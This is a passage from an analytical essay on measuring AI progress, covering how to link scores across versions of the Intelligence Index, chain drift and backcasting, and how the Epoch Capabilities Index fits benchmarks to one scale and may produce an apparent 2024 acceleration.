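| 4 | 98.2 | 88.1 |

On the new version, the two weaker models are 15 points apart, and so are the two stronger ones. On the old version, the weaker pair is 23.1 points apart and the stronger pair only 2.9. A line through the weaker pair therefore converts one point on the new version to 1.54 points on the old, while a line through the stronger pair converts it to 0.20. Using the stronger pair as linking models makes later progress look about an eighth as large as using the weaker pair would.

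The flat line is a reasonable forecast of scores on the old version, because a better model would gain very little there. For the same reason, it is useless as a measure of growth. A constant difference avoids the flat slope but leaves a false acceleration at the break.

Converting the old scores to the new scale doesn't help much, because it also magnifies the noise. Near the ceiling, each old point becomes about 5 new points, so a standard error of 1.5 points on the old version grows to more than 7 on the new one.

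Using models from the middle of the old scale as the link solves part of the problem. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) places two mathematics tests on a shared scale, where AIME has a floor for weak models and MATH-500 has a ceiling for strong ones. A test that no longer separates the leaders can still separate weaker models that all score near zero on its successor. Lin and Lin also found that rankings from a large pool of benchmarks agreed better with held-out results than rankings from ten benchmarks of an old Intelligence Index, with an average rank correlation of 0.839 against 0.804. They tested rankings, not growth rates, but the result suggests that maintainers lose useful information when they drop old benchmarks.

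### Few linking models, all at the top

A straight line can be a very poor way to convert scores between versions of an index, as happens with versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. Three leading models have published scores on both versions: GPT-5.2 went from 73 to 50, Gemini 3 Pro from 73 to 48 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 70 to 49. Claude Fable 5 later scored 64.9 on version 4.0. A least-squares line through the three pairs is flat, so it converts that 64.9 to 72 on version 3.0, which is below GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro even though Claude Fable 5 scored well above both on version 4.0.

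If the difference between the two scales is constant, Fable 5 would score between 85.9 and 89.9 on the old scale, depending on the linking model. If the ratio is constant, it would score between 92.7 and 98.7. The best-fitting line through the three linking models is exactly flat and gives every model a score of 72. That would put Fable 5 one point behind December's leaders, although it beat GPT-5.2 by 15 points on version 4.0. The linking models' scores are so close together that rounding to whole numbers could have tilted the line steeply up or down.

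Checking the slope of a link takes many models. Costa calculated that the slope had to differ from 1 by about 25 percent for the links with six and seven models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10 percent difference as reliably would take roughly 23 to 31 models with the same noise and spread of scores. A wider spread reduces the number needed, since doubling the spread improves the precision of the slope as much as quadrupling the number of models. Costa therefore recommends choosing linking models from across the old score range and from several model families.

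### One real break linked in every way

The move from version 4.0 to 4.1 in June 2026 offers a better overlap, because Artificial Analysis announced version 4.1 scores for eight models that also have published 4.0 scores. The next model to set a record was Claude Opus 5, which scored 61 on version 4.1 in July, 45 days after Fable 5 scored 64.9 on version 4.0. The table converts Opus 5's score to the 4.0 scale.

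| Link | Opus 5 on the 4.0 scale | Gain over Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference through Fable 5 | 65.9 | 1.0 |
| Average difference of all eight models | 69.5 | 4.6 |
| Difference through MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 72.8 | 7.9 |
| Ratio through Fable 5 | 66.0 | 1.1 |
| Ratio through MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 78.1 | 13.2 |
| Line through all eight models | 64.8 | −0.1 |
| Line through the top three | 65.9 | 1.0 |
| Percentiles | – | – |

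The estimates differ by more than 13 points. As yearly rates, the gains range from about −1 to 107 points. Percentile matching cannot convert Opus 5's score because Opus 5 scored higher than all eight linking models. It converts GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 points on version 4.1 to 64.0 on version 4.0.

The most plausible score for Opus 5 is about 66, because two of the three strongest linking models also come from its developer, Anthropic, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro is a weaker model from another company. This estimate assumes that the change of tests would have affected Opus 5's score as it affected the scores of the models most similar to it. Rounding could also shift the estimate by up to a point, which is as large as the whole gain. Even the best link therefore can't establish whether the frontier rose on the old scale in those six weeks.

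The eight models' scores show that version 4.1 stretched the scale. A line fitted to predict new scores from old ones has a slope of 1.48, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.0 to 1.9. A gap of 10 points on version 4.0 therefore corresponds to roughly 15 points on 4.1. Gaps among the top three models are almost the same on both versions, so most of the stretching is between those three and the rest.

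### Chaining many short versions

Each additional link adds error. If every link has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the standard error after five links is about 4.5 points. If all five links are off by 2 points in the same direction, the total error is 10 points. The slopes of the linking lines multiply, so if five lines are each 10 percent too flat, the measured gain is 59 percent of the true gain.

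Economists test a price index for chain drift by checking whether it returns to its starting value when prices do. Converting a score from version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index to version 4.3 and back allows a similar test. Fable 5 lost 14.9 points between the two versions, from 64.9 to 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 27.2, from 57.2 to 30. Subtracting Fable 5's loss converts a score of 60 on version 4.0 to 45.1 on 4.3. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss to convert it back gives 72.3, which is 12.3 points above the original score even though the models haven't changed.

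A chain linked through strong models at one break and weaker ones at the next can drift a long way, much as in Diewert's example, though the cause there was shoppers stocking up during a sale. Using the same model at every break removes the inconsistency but makes the whole series depend on that model's particular strengths.

Analysts can't follow the IMF's advice to link at most once a year when they chain the Intelligence Index. They can at least skip short-lived versions such as 4.2, which Artificial Analysis called an interim update, and link two longer-lasting versions directly if some models have scores on both.

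Diewert suggests another remedy for price indices, a multilateral index, which compares many periods at once instead of one pair at a time. The counterpart for AI is to fit a statistical model to all available scores jointly, which Ho and colleagues call "stitching" benchmarks together.

### Backcasting

Backcasting avoids converting between scales. The maintainers run older models on the new version, so the analyst can measure growth on a single scale.

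When statistical offices add a product to the basket, they often have to estimate its earlier price, because shops can rarely supply accurate prices from two or three years ago. In the IMF's example, an office adds brisket and corned beef. It assumes that the price of brisket followed that of stewing beef, a similar cut, and that the price of corned beef followed the average for meat. Maintainers of AI indexes can often measure earlier performance directly, because they can still run last year's open models on today's tests.

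Developers may withdraw their closed models before a maintainer decides which candidate benchmarks to adopt. A maintainer who wants a long series therefore has to test record-setting models on all the candidates while those models are still available.

Maintainers on a budget will also find it easiest to backcast cheap open models, but a frontier series needs the expensive record-holders. On version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis, an average task cost $3.25 with Fable 5, $1.78 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.04 with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one run of Fable 5 cost as much as about 80 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the Artificial Analysis table that Lin and Lin used, which covered 605 model configurations and 14 benchmarks, 36 percent of the cells were empty.

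Changes to the testing software can also bias comparisons between old and new models. An old model may score higher with repaired software, such as Hugging Face's for version 2 of its leaderboard, than it could have at release. Agentic tests can instead put old models at a disadvantage. On GDPval-AA v2, an early chat model with a short context window and no training in tool use could fail because of those limits, regardless of its skill at office work. Adapting the test to such a model would make the comparison fairer in one respect, but the old and new models would then have taken different tests.

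If the new version is much harder, the oldest models all score near zero on it, so the early part of the backcast series gives little information about how fast models were improving.

Contamination can also distort the comparison, because only models trained after a test became public can have seen its questions. The problem is worse when an analyst keeps testing new models on an old version, because the old version's questions have been public for longer.

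*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends anchor items, a standard tool in educational testing. Examiners replace most questions from one test to the next but keep some, and they hold the estimated difficulty of those fixed. For AI, the anchor questions would have to stay private, or models would gradually learn them and the linked scores would show false progress. The paper suggests that the BIG-Bench tasks could link the two versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard. But the six benchmarks in the first version's final table don't include BIG-Bench, so someone would first have to run the old models on it.

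### Whether an official linked series exists

Neither Hugging Face nor Artificial Analysis appears to have published a chain-linked series of its index. Hugging Face archived the old results without offering a conversion between the old and new averages. Artificial Analysis announced versions 4.1 and 4.2 of its Intelligence Index with new scores and a description of the changes, but without a link factor or equivalent scores on the old scale. Its separate Progress Index is the closest thing to an official long series.

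Price statisticians share a common manual. According to the IMF's *Update of the Consumer Price Index Manual*, the United Nations Statistical Commission endorsed the revised version in March 2020, after nearly 60 countries gave detailed feedback. AI indices have no comparable standard for overlaps between versions, so an analyst who wants a linked series has to build it from paired scores in announcements, news reports and old copies of the leaderboards.

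## Fitting all benchmarks to one capability scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no numbered versions, although Epoch AI keeps adding and correcting benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, from all available scores, rather than averaging scores and repairing the series after each change. It repeats the whole calculation when new results arrive. Any model with scores on two benchmarks helps to link them, so the fit uses hundreds of linking models. The resulting series has no visible breaks, but each recalculation can change the scores of old models.

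### From exam questions to whole benchmarks

The method comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Researchers use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the students' right and wrong answers. A student who solves ten hard questions gets a higher estimate than one who solves ten easy ones.

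Ho and colleagues apply the theory to whole benchmarks because many benchmark makers publish only average scores, not results for each question. They use the logistic curve that describes a single benchmark and estimate the values that best reproduce the scores: a capability $C_m$ for each model $m$, and a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$ for each benchmark $b$.

An example with invented scores shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50 percent on A, model Z scores 50 percent on B, and model Y scores 88 percent on A and 12 percent on B. On the logistic curve, Y is 2 units above the difficulty of A and 2 units below the difficulty of B. B is therefore 4 units harder than A, and Z is 4 units more capable than X.

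One shared model is far too few to link two benchmarks when their slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. They left out every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because estimating the benchmarks' relative difficulty requires enough models in common between them. They then chose the parameter values that minimised the squared errors, with a small penalty on large values. The fit has 253 free parameters, or about one for every five scores.

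### Fixing the zero and the unit

The curve depends only on the product $a_b(C_m - D_b)$, and two changes leave this product as it was:

$$C_m \to C_m + \delta, \quad D_b \to D_b + \delta$$

$$a_b \to k\,a_b, \quad C_m \to C_m/k, \quad D_b \to D_b/k$$

The first change moves the scale's zero and the second changes its unit, so Ho and colleagues had to fix both by convention, using WinoGrande. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index instead sets the sum of the difficulties to 0 and the geometric mean of the slopes to 1.

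Epoch AI then converts these raw values to the public scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. If $C_a$ and $C_b$ are the raw capabilities of these two anchors, a model with raw capability $C$ gets the index score

$$I = 130 + 20\,\frac{C - C_a}{C_b - C_a}$$

The formula divides one difference by another, so neither the raw zero nor the raw unit affects the result. If the frontier gains $r$ raw units a year, its growth in index points is

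$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{20\,r}{C_b - C_a}$$

The rate in points therefore depends on both the pace of the frontier and the raw gap between the two anchors. Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gap of 0.84, so their frontier rate of 0.55 units a year equals 13.1 index points a year. If the gap were 0.70 in a later fit and the raw rate were unchanged, the same progress would equal 15.7 points a year.

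These figures are only illustrative, because the paper lists GPT-5 at high effort, while Epoch AI originally set the value of 150 for GPT-5 at medium effort, as its staff explained in a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The choice of anchor has a similar effect. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI uses the one from June 2024 as the anchor. The October version has a raw capability of 1.97 in the paper. Rebasing the scale to that version would shrink the gap to 0.68 and make the growth rate 16.2 points a year.

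A change in the raw gap between the two anchor models due to new data is easier to overlook, because the anchors keep their public scores of 130 and 150 while all the other scores move. Suppose the gap widens by 5 percent and every other model keeps its raw distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Fable 5 would fall from 162.5 to 160.9 points, LLaMA-7B would rise from 96.0 to 97.6, and the measured growth between them would shrink by about 5 percent.

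METR's time horizon provides a check on the conversion. Ho and colleagues found that the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 for each raw unit, so the horizon doubles every 0.19 units, or 4.5 index points. When Epoch AI launched the index, it reported roughly 5 points per doubling. The index has since added METR's results, so a close match today would be weaker evidence that the conversion is right.

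### What a saturated score contributes

The original method found a single best value for each unknown. Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). In 2026 it changed to a Bayesian model to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

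The Bayesian model starts with wide ranges for the capabilities and difficulties, then identifies which combinations of values are plausible given the scores. An AI model's published score is its mean capability across these combinations, and its 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI sets the anchors at 130 and 150 in every combination, so they have no interval. The intervals of all other AI models describe their position relative to the anchors.

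Scores can only lie between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI models their scatter with a beta distribution, which has the same limits. If $\mu$ is the score expected from the logistic curve, the standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50 percent. The noise shrinks towards both ends. A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first clips all scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999.

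A benchmark's slope determines the range of capability over which its scores are useful. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at 140 index points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 index points | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 index points | 59% | 72% |
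| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If frontier models gain 14 points a year on the capability scale, their scores will take about two and a half years to rise from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI.

Neither benchmark is very informative near the ends of its curve. Suppose $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, a typical value under Epoch AI's starting assumptions. At a score of 50 percent on ARC-AGI, an error of one standard deviation shifts the implied capability by 1.9 index points. At 98 percent the noise is smaller, but the curve is so flat that a one-standard-deviation error shifts the estimate by 6.8 points. On WeirdML, the corresponding shifts are 5 and 18 points.

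A perfect score gives an even less reliable estimate of capability. Clipping changes it to 99.9 percent, which corresponds to 178 index points on ARC-AGI's curve and 232 on WeirdML's. Clipping at 99.99 percent would raise these values to 189 and 261. Because the values depend on the clipping rule, we can infer almost nothing about the model from them except that its capability is well above the benchmark's difficulty.

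Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, after adjusting for guessing and known errors in the questions. It uses all the scores of a model that meets this condition, including those near 0 or 1.

Some scores are much more precise than others. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.1, which is very close to one of the anchors, has an interval about 2 points wide, from 148.6 to 150.8. An early 7-billion-parameter chat model from Stability AI has a score of 54 and an interval from 33 to 72. It is far from both anchors, and few benchmarks are easy enough to measure such a weak model.

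The method's main advantage over a weighted average is that a saturated benchmark doesn't hold down the index's growth. GSM8K can stay in the fit and help place 2023 models while having almost no influence on the scores of the newest ones. But a new leading model's score then depends mostly on the few benchmarks that are still hard for it, which are often the newest and have the least certain difficulty estimates.

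### Why old scores move

When every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores could fit either a slightly harder benchmark with a steep curve or a much harder one with a shallow curve. If the best model has 150 index points and scores 2 percent, for example, the benchmark's difficulty would be about 169 with ARC-AGI's slope and about 199 with WeirdML's.

Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Once models reach the middle of a benchmark's curve, the difficulty estimate becomes more reliable and may fall. The capability scores of models that did well on the benchmark can then fall too, because they were based on an estimate that was too high.

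Because Epoch AI fits all results jointly, a model's score can also change without any new results for that model. The paper's main analysis covers models from 2023 onwards, and a second analysis adds about 100 older benchmark results. Adding them raises GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62 and lowers GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.61, which shrinks the gap between them by 6 percent.

Small shifts in scores can change which models held the record. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any other model. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus ended that run with 126.5 points against GPT-4's 126.2, and both models have intervals more than 6 points wide. If a new fit raised GPT-4 by half a point relative to the others, Claude 3 Opus would drop out of the frontier series and GPT-4 would lead for six more weeks, until GPT-4 Turbo.

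The fit also has no explicit weights, so the choice of benchmarks determines how much each skill counts. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, because each half would contribute its own score. In the Bayesian version, a split could also make the intervals too narrow, because the fit would treat two closely related scores as separate evidence.

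Epoch AI's current list contains the old and new versions of FrontierMath, but to avoid such double counting, it uses only the new score in the fit when a model has both. It still counts Tiers 1 to 3 and Tier 4 as separate benchmarks, as it does the first two editions of ARC-AGI. These differ in difficulty, so separating them also adds information. Using a single FrontierMath score instead would change the index slightly.

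### How much the growth rate depends on the method

Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with different benchmarks, different rules for including models and a different curve. To test the choice of benchmarks, they reran the analysis 100 times, dropping a random share of the benchmarks each time. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95 percent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimate therefore doesn't seem to depend on any single benchmark. But this test can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as the collection's emphasis on mathematics and reasoning.

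Using a different benchmark to fix the scale changed the capability estimates very little. Lowering the minimum number of benchmarks per model also gave similar results, though more models had implausibly high or low estimates.

The starting date made a bigger difference. Including models from before 2023 lowered the estimate of frontier growth to 0.42 units a year (95 percent interval 0.37 to 0.46), about a quarter less than in the main analysis. The difference may reflect slower progress in the early years, since the researchers estimate that the pace changed in 2024. It may also come from sparse data, as there were only a handful of models between 2019 and 2023.

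Ho and colleagues also tested whether developers' attention to particular benchmarks inflates the estimates. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had reported a result on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared nine optimized-for benchmarks with ten others. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, or about eleven weeks of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, with an average p-value of 0.22.

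With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Measured growth would stay the same if developers inflated all models' scores equally, but it would look too fast if they inflated newer models' scores more.

The last check concerns the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent:

$$s_{m,b} = \text{clip}\big(a_b(C_m - D_b),\,[0,1]\big)$$

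The logistic and linear versions predicted held-out scores about equally well. They explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation, respectively, and both had a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

This result supports the general approach but doesn't settle which score gains count as equal. On the straight line, a rise from 88 to 95 percent equals one from 43 to 50, while on the logistic curve it counts for more than three times as much. The paper compares only how well the two curves predict scores and doesn't give a growth rate for the straight line. The choice of curve has somewhat less effect on the growth rate at the frontier because models usually pass through the middle range of several benchmarks, where the two curves have similar shapes.

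### One number for several skills

The index assumes that a single capability explains a model's scores on all benchmarks, from geography to programming. Ho and colleagues' fit explains, on average, 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 percent on those with more than 40. The remaining errors are partly systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

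Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. For each index, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, against 166 overall. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 in software engineering, three points above Astra.

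These indices are useful for comparing the profiles of two models, but they can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics or in programming. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales all fields to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so equal growth in the two series is a result of the calculation.

Several dimensions would describe the models better than one, but they are harder to estimate. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent extension, separates fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests, and also places groups of humans on these scales. Four of its ten runs converged on a second solution, which shifts the projected dates for models to overtake the human groups by months to years.

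Two indexes built with the same method have different scales if they use different data. According to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fits an internal variant of the index to a mix of its own benchmarks and public ones, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. If the two scores for the same model differ by 5 points, the difference could come entirely from the benchmarks.

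### Changes since the launch

Epoch AI has changed nearly every part of the calculation since it launched the index in 2025. The table compares the method used in the paper and the first public version with the current method. The current counts come from Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

| | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 38 in the paper, "nearly 40" at launch | 59 |
| Models | 179 in the paper | 264 |
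| Fitting method | Least squares | Bayesian |
| Minimum data for a model | Four scores | Four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Different effort settings | Separate entries | Best score on each benchmark |
| Upper anchor (150) | GPT-5 at medium effort | GPT-5, all settings combined |

Epoch AI has changed the set of benchmarks in the index several times. Its overview page gives the total as 41, and in July 2026 it announced that seven newly tracked benchmarks would be added to the index. The list now includes long agentic tasks, such as the programming test MirrorCode, alongside old tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag.

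Corrections to existing benchmarks also affect the fit. After a review found many faulty problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI rescaled the old scores to a lower maximum, which makes them usable without new runs. It assumes an error rate of 43 percent for Tiers 1 to 3, so a model that solved 30 percent of the original problems now counts as having solved 53 percent. If a model matched some of the faulty answers, however, the correction overstates its capability.

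In early 2026, Epoch AI began using a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings, such as effort levels and hosting providers, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With four equally good settings and noise of 2 percentage points, it would be about 2 points too high on average. In the middle of the curve, that error adds 0.4 index points on ARC-AGI and 1 point on WeirdML. Newer models usually have more settings, so the rule may slightly increase measured growth.

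Combining settings can also widen the gap between the anchors. GPT-5's best scores across all settings are at least as high as its scores at medium effort, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no effort settings to combine. If the gap grows, each raw unit converts to fewer points, which works against the first effect.

The refitted scores combine the effects of such changes. The next table compares values that Epoch AI published at different times. The two June scores come from a ProPakistani report and are whole numbers.

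| Model | Earlier score | 1 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 138.8 (high effort) | 141.1 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 142.0 (medium effort) | 145.9 | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 (June) | 161.7 | about +1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 (June) | 162.5 | about +1.5 |

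Epoch AI's earlier figure for GPT-5 mini covers only medium effort, so part of the increase probably comes from combining effort settings. The other changes can't be separated into the effects of new benchmarks, new scores and changes in method.

Mixing scores from different dates can distort a growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 points, and Claude Fable 5 had 161 when it took the lead in June. These scores imply growth of about 13 points a year between the two models' releases. In the September data, where both scores come from the same fit, the rate is about 17 points a year. Anyone measuring growth should therefore download the whole series at once and record the date.

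GPT-6 Astra scores highest in Lee's figures, at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June, reaches 165.3 in early September, when Astra was new. Astra was therefore close to the existing trend, as far as scores from two different fits can be compared.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on the index. Hong tried these two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No one could have predicted this result from the index, because its anchors are two AI models and no point on its scale corresponds to human performance.

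## Whether the measured acceleration of 2024 comes from joining different benchmarks

The best AI models began to improve 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, according to the capability scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight segments to the best models' scores over time, with the break at the date that gave the best fit. The scores rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. Few benchmarks can separate the best models of both periods, so this comparison depends on how the scale joins older benchmarks to newer ones.

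### The estimate and its false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the true pace of growth. In a typical simulation, 600 models and 30 steadily harder benchmarks appeared over ten years, and each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Capability grew steadily up to a chosen date and faster after it. They then fitted the scale to the scores alone and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

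With moderate noise, a doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months, provided that all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a doubling is as likely as not beforehand and the test always catches a real one, the probability that the doubling is real after an alarm is 1/1.38, or 72 percent. The historical result of 1.95 is just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so it didn't trigger the alarm. The paper recommends the method only as a monitoring tool, alongside other evidence. In their online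 summary, Ho and colleagues mention the two to three months but not the false alarms.

Epoch AI has since repeated the estimate with more data and other methods.

| Data and method | Change of pace | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models since 2023 | 0.352 to 0.689 units a year (1.95 times) | April 2024 |
| Ho and colleagues, with earlier models | about 1.7 times | mid-2024 |
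| Epoch Capabilities Index, back to December 2021 | about 8 to 15 points a year (1.9 times) | April 2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, separate lines for reasoning and other models | 6 and 14 points a year (2.3 times) | September 2024 |
| METR's time horizons | 1.4 times | October 2024 |

The third row comes from a post in which Epoch AI warns that its estimates for the years before 2023 are very uncertain. Those years determine the slower of the two slopes. The last row is the comparison Epoch AI offers to support its own result.

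The April date is five months earlier than OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, but they could still be the cause. If the frontier jumps on one date and the two fitted segments have to meet, the best-fitting line starts to climb before the jump. New benchmarks could also have caused the bend without appearing in the same month, because the fit uses all scores at once and a benchmark from 2025 can help place a model from early 2024.

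### How steady progress could look like a bend

Gregory Lewis suggests another explanation in his 2026 EA Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*: the models may have improved at a steady pace while the benchmarks changed. In the Epoch fit, benchmarks released since 2024 have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination (slope) of older ones. Without the fit's penalty, which pulls all slopes towards zero, the ratio is about 2. The new benchmarks also lean towards mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models.

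The fit already corrects for steeper benchmarks, because it divides by the slope when it converts a gain in score into a gain in capability. Dividing 1.95 by 1.5 and treating the resulting 1.3 as the true acceleration would therefore correct for steepness twice. The fit could still estimate the slopes wrongly. If the newer benchmarks are 20 percent steeper than estimated, the growth measured on them is 20 percent too high.

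An invented example shows why such an error is hard to notice. One benchmark covers the frontier up to year 2, and another covers it from then on. In the first scenario, capability grows by 1 unit a year throughout, and the new benchmark is twice as steep as the old one. In the second, both benchmarks are equally steep, but capability growth doubles to 2 units a year after year 2. The table gives the best model's score in percent.

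| Year | Old benchmark, steady pace | Old benchmark, pace doubles | New benchmark, steady pace | New benchmark, pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

The scenarios have the same old-benchmark scores up to year 2 and the same new-benchmark scores from year 2 on. They differ only in the old benchmark's last scores and the new benchmark's first ones, which are the scores that faulty questions, guessing and noise distort most.

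The fit can still distinguish the scenarios because it assumes that all benchmarks have the same curve, except that it can be shifted and stretched for each one. On that curve, a score of 88 percent on the old benchmark in year 3 implies a steady pace. But if the old benchmark has a few unusually hard questions that make its curve flatten early, a model might score 88 percent even if the pace had doubled. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the scores establish the order of the models but not the distances between them. Psychologists make this weaker assumption about human tests in a method called Mokken scaling.

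Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line instead of the logistic curve, but this check doesn't settle whether the measured acceleration of 2024 comes from joining different benchmarks, because it still assumed the same shape for every benchmark.

For progress to have been steady, the newer benchmarks would have to be roughly twice as steep as estimated. The logit of a score rises at a rate equal to the benchmark's slope times the growth rate of capability. If the newer benchmarks are 1.5 times as steep as the older ones and capability grew 1.95 times as fast, logits rose about 2.9 times as fast on the newer benchmarks. Steady progress would produce the same rise only if the newer benchmarks were 2.9 times as steep as the older ones. A smaller error is easier to believe, but it would explain only part of the acceleration. If the newer benchmarks were 2 times as steep as the older ones,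 an acceleration of about 1.5 times would remain. The calculation combines averages from two different fits, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

The shift in subject matter could change the slope of the series even if every curve had the assumed shape. Suppose that models gain a constant 1 unit a year in factual knowledge and 2 units a year in reasoning. A set of benchmarks that depends 80 percent on knowledge and 20 percent on reasoning records growth of 1.2 units a year. With the proportions reversed, it records 1.8, so measured growth rises by half although neither skill is improving faster.

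Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really have steeper slopes, and the fit may correct for this properly. The older benchmarks' low slopes may also result from thin data, since most scores come from recent models, which are close to the ceiling on those tests. Lewis compared simple averages before and after an arbitrary date, looked up some missing release dates by hand, and didn't refit the index on older or newer benchmarks alone.

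People's impressions of the models are a weak outside check. In an FAQ, Epoch AI writes that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Yet Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 and GPT-4 about 0.6 units apart and GPT-4 and GPT-5 about 1.0 units apart, while many people found the second step less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, or that the sparse early data misplaced GPT-3. Lewis thinks the distances result largely from the fit's assumptions. We can't tell from people's impressions which explanation is right, but those impressions don't support the claim that progress sped up.

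### The same problem in school tests

Schools face a similar problem when they measure a child's progress over several years, because a test for eight-year-olds is too easy for twelve-year-olds. Test makers join the tests for successive grades into one scale, a procedure called vertical scaling. Lewis calls it the closest human counterpart to the Epoch index and says it is notoriously difficult. Older pupils' yearly gains come out smaller or larger depending on the method, and little evidence outside the tests can show which result is right.

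The same test answers can show steady, slowing or accelerating growth, depending on the curve used to relate scores to ability. Suppose that typical pupils in three successive grades answer 50, 73 and 88 percent of a shared set of questions correctly. On the logistic curve, they gain 1 unit each year. If scores rise in a straight line with ability, they gain 23 points and then 15, so learning seems to slow by about a third. On the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 100 percent much more slowly, they gain 0.9 units and then 1.6, so learning seems to speed up by more than 80 percent.

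Vertical scaling also uses better data than the Epoch index. A question bank for a human test may contain hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of people. The Epoch index has a few dozen benchmarks and a few hundred models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

### METR's time horizons

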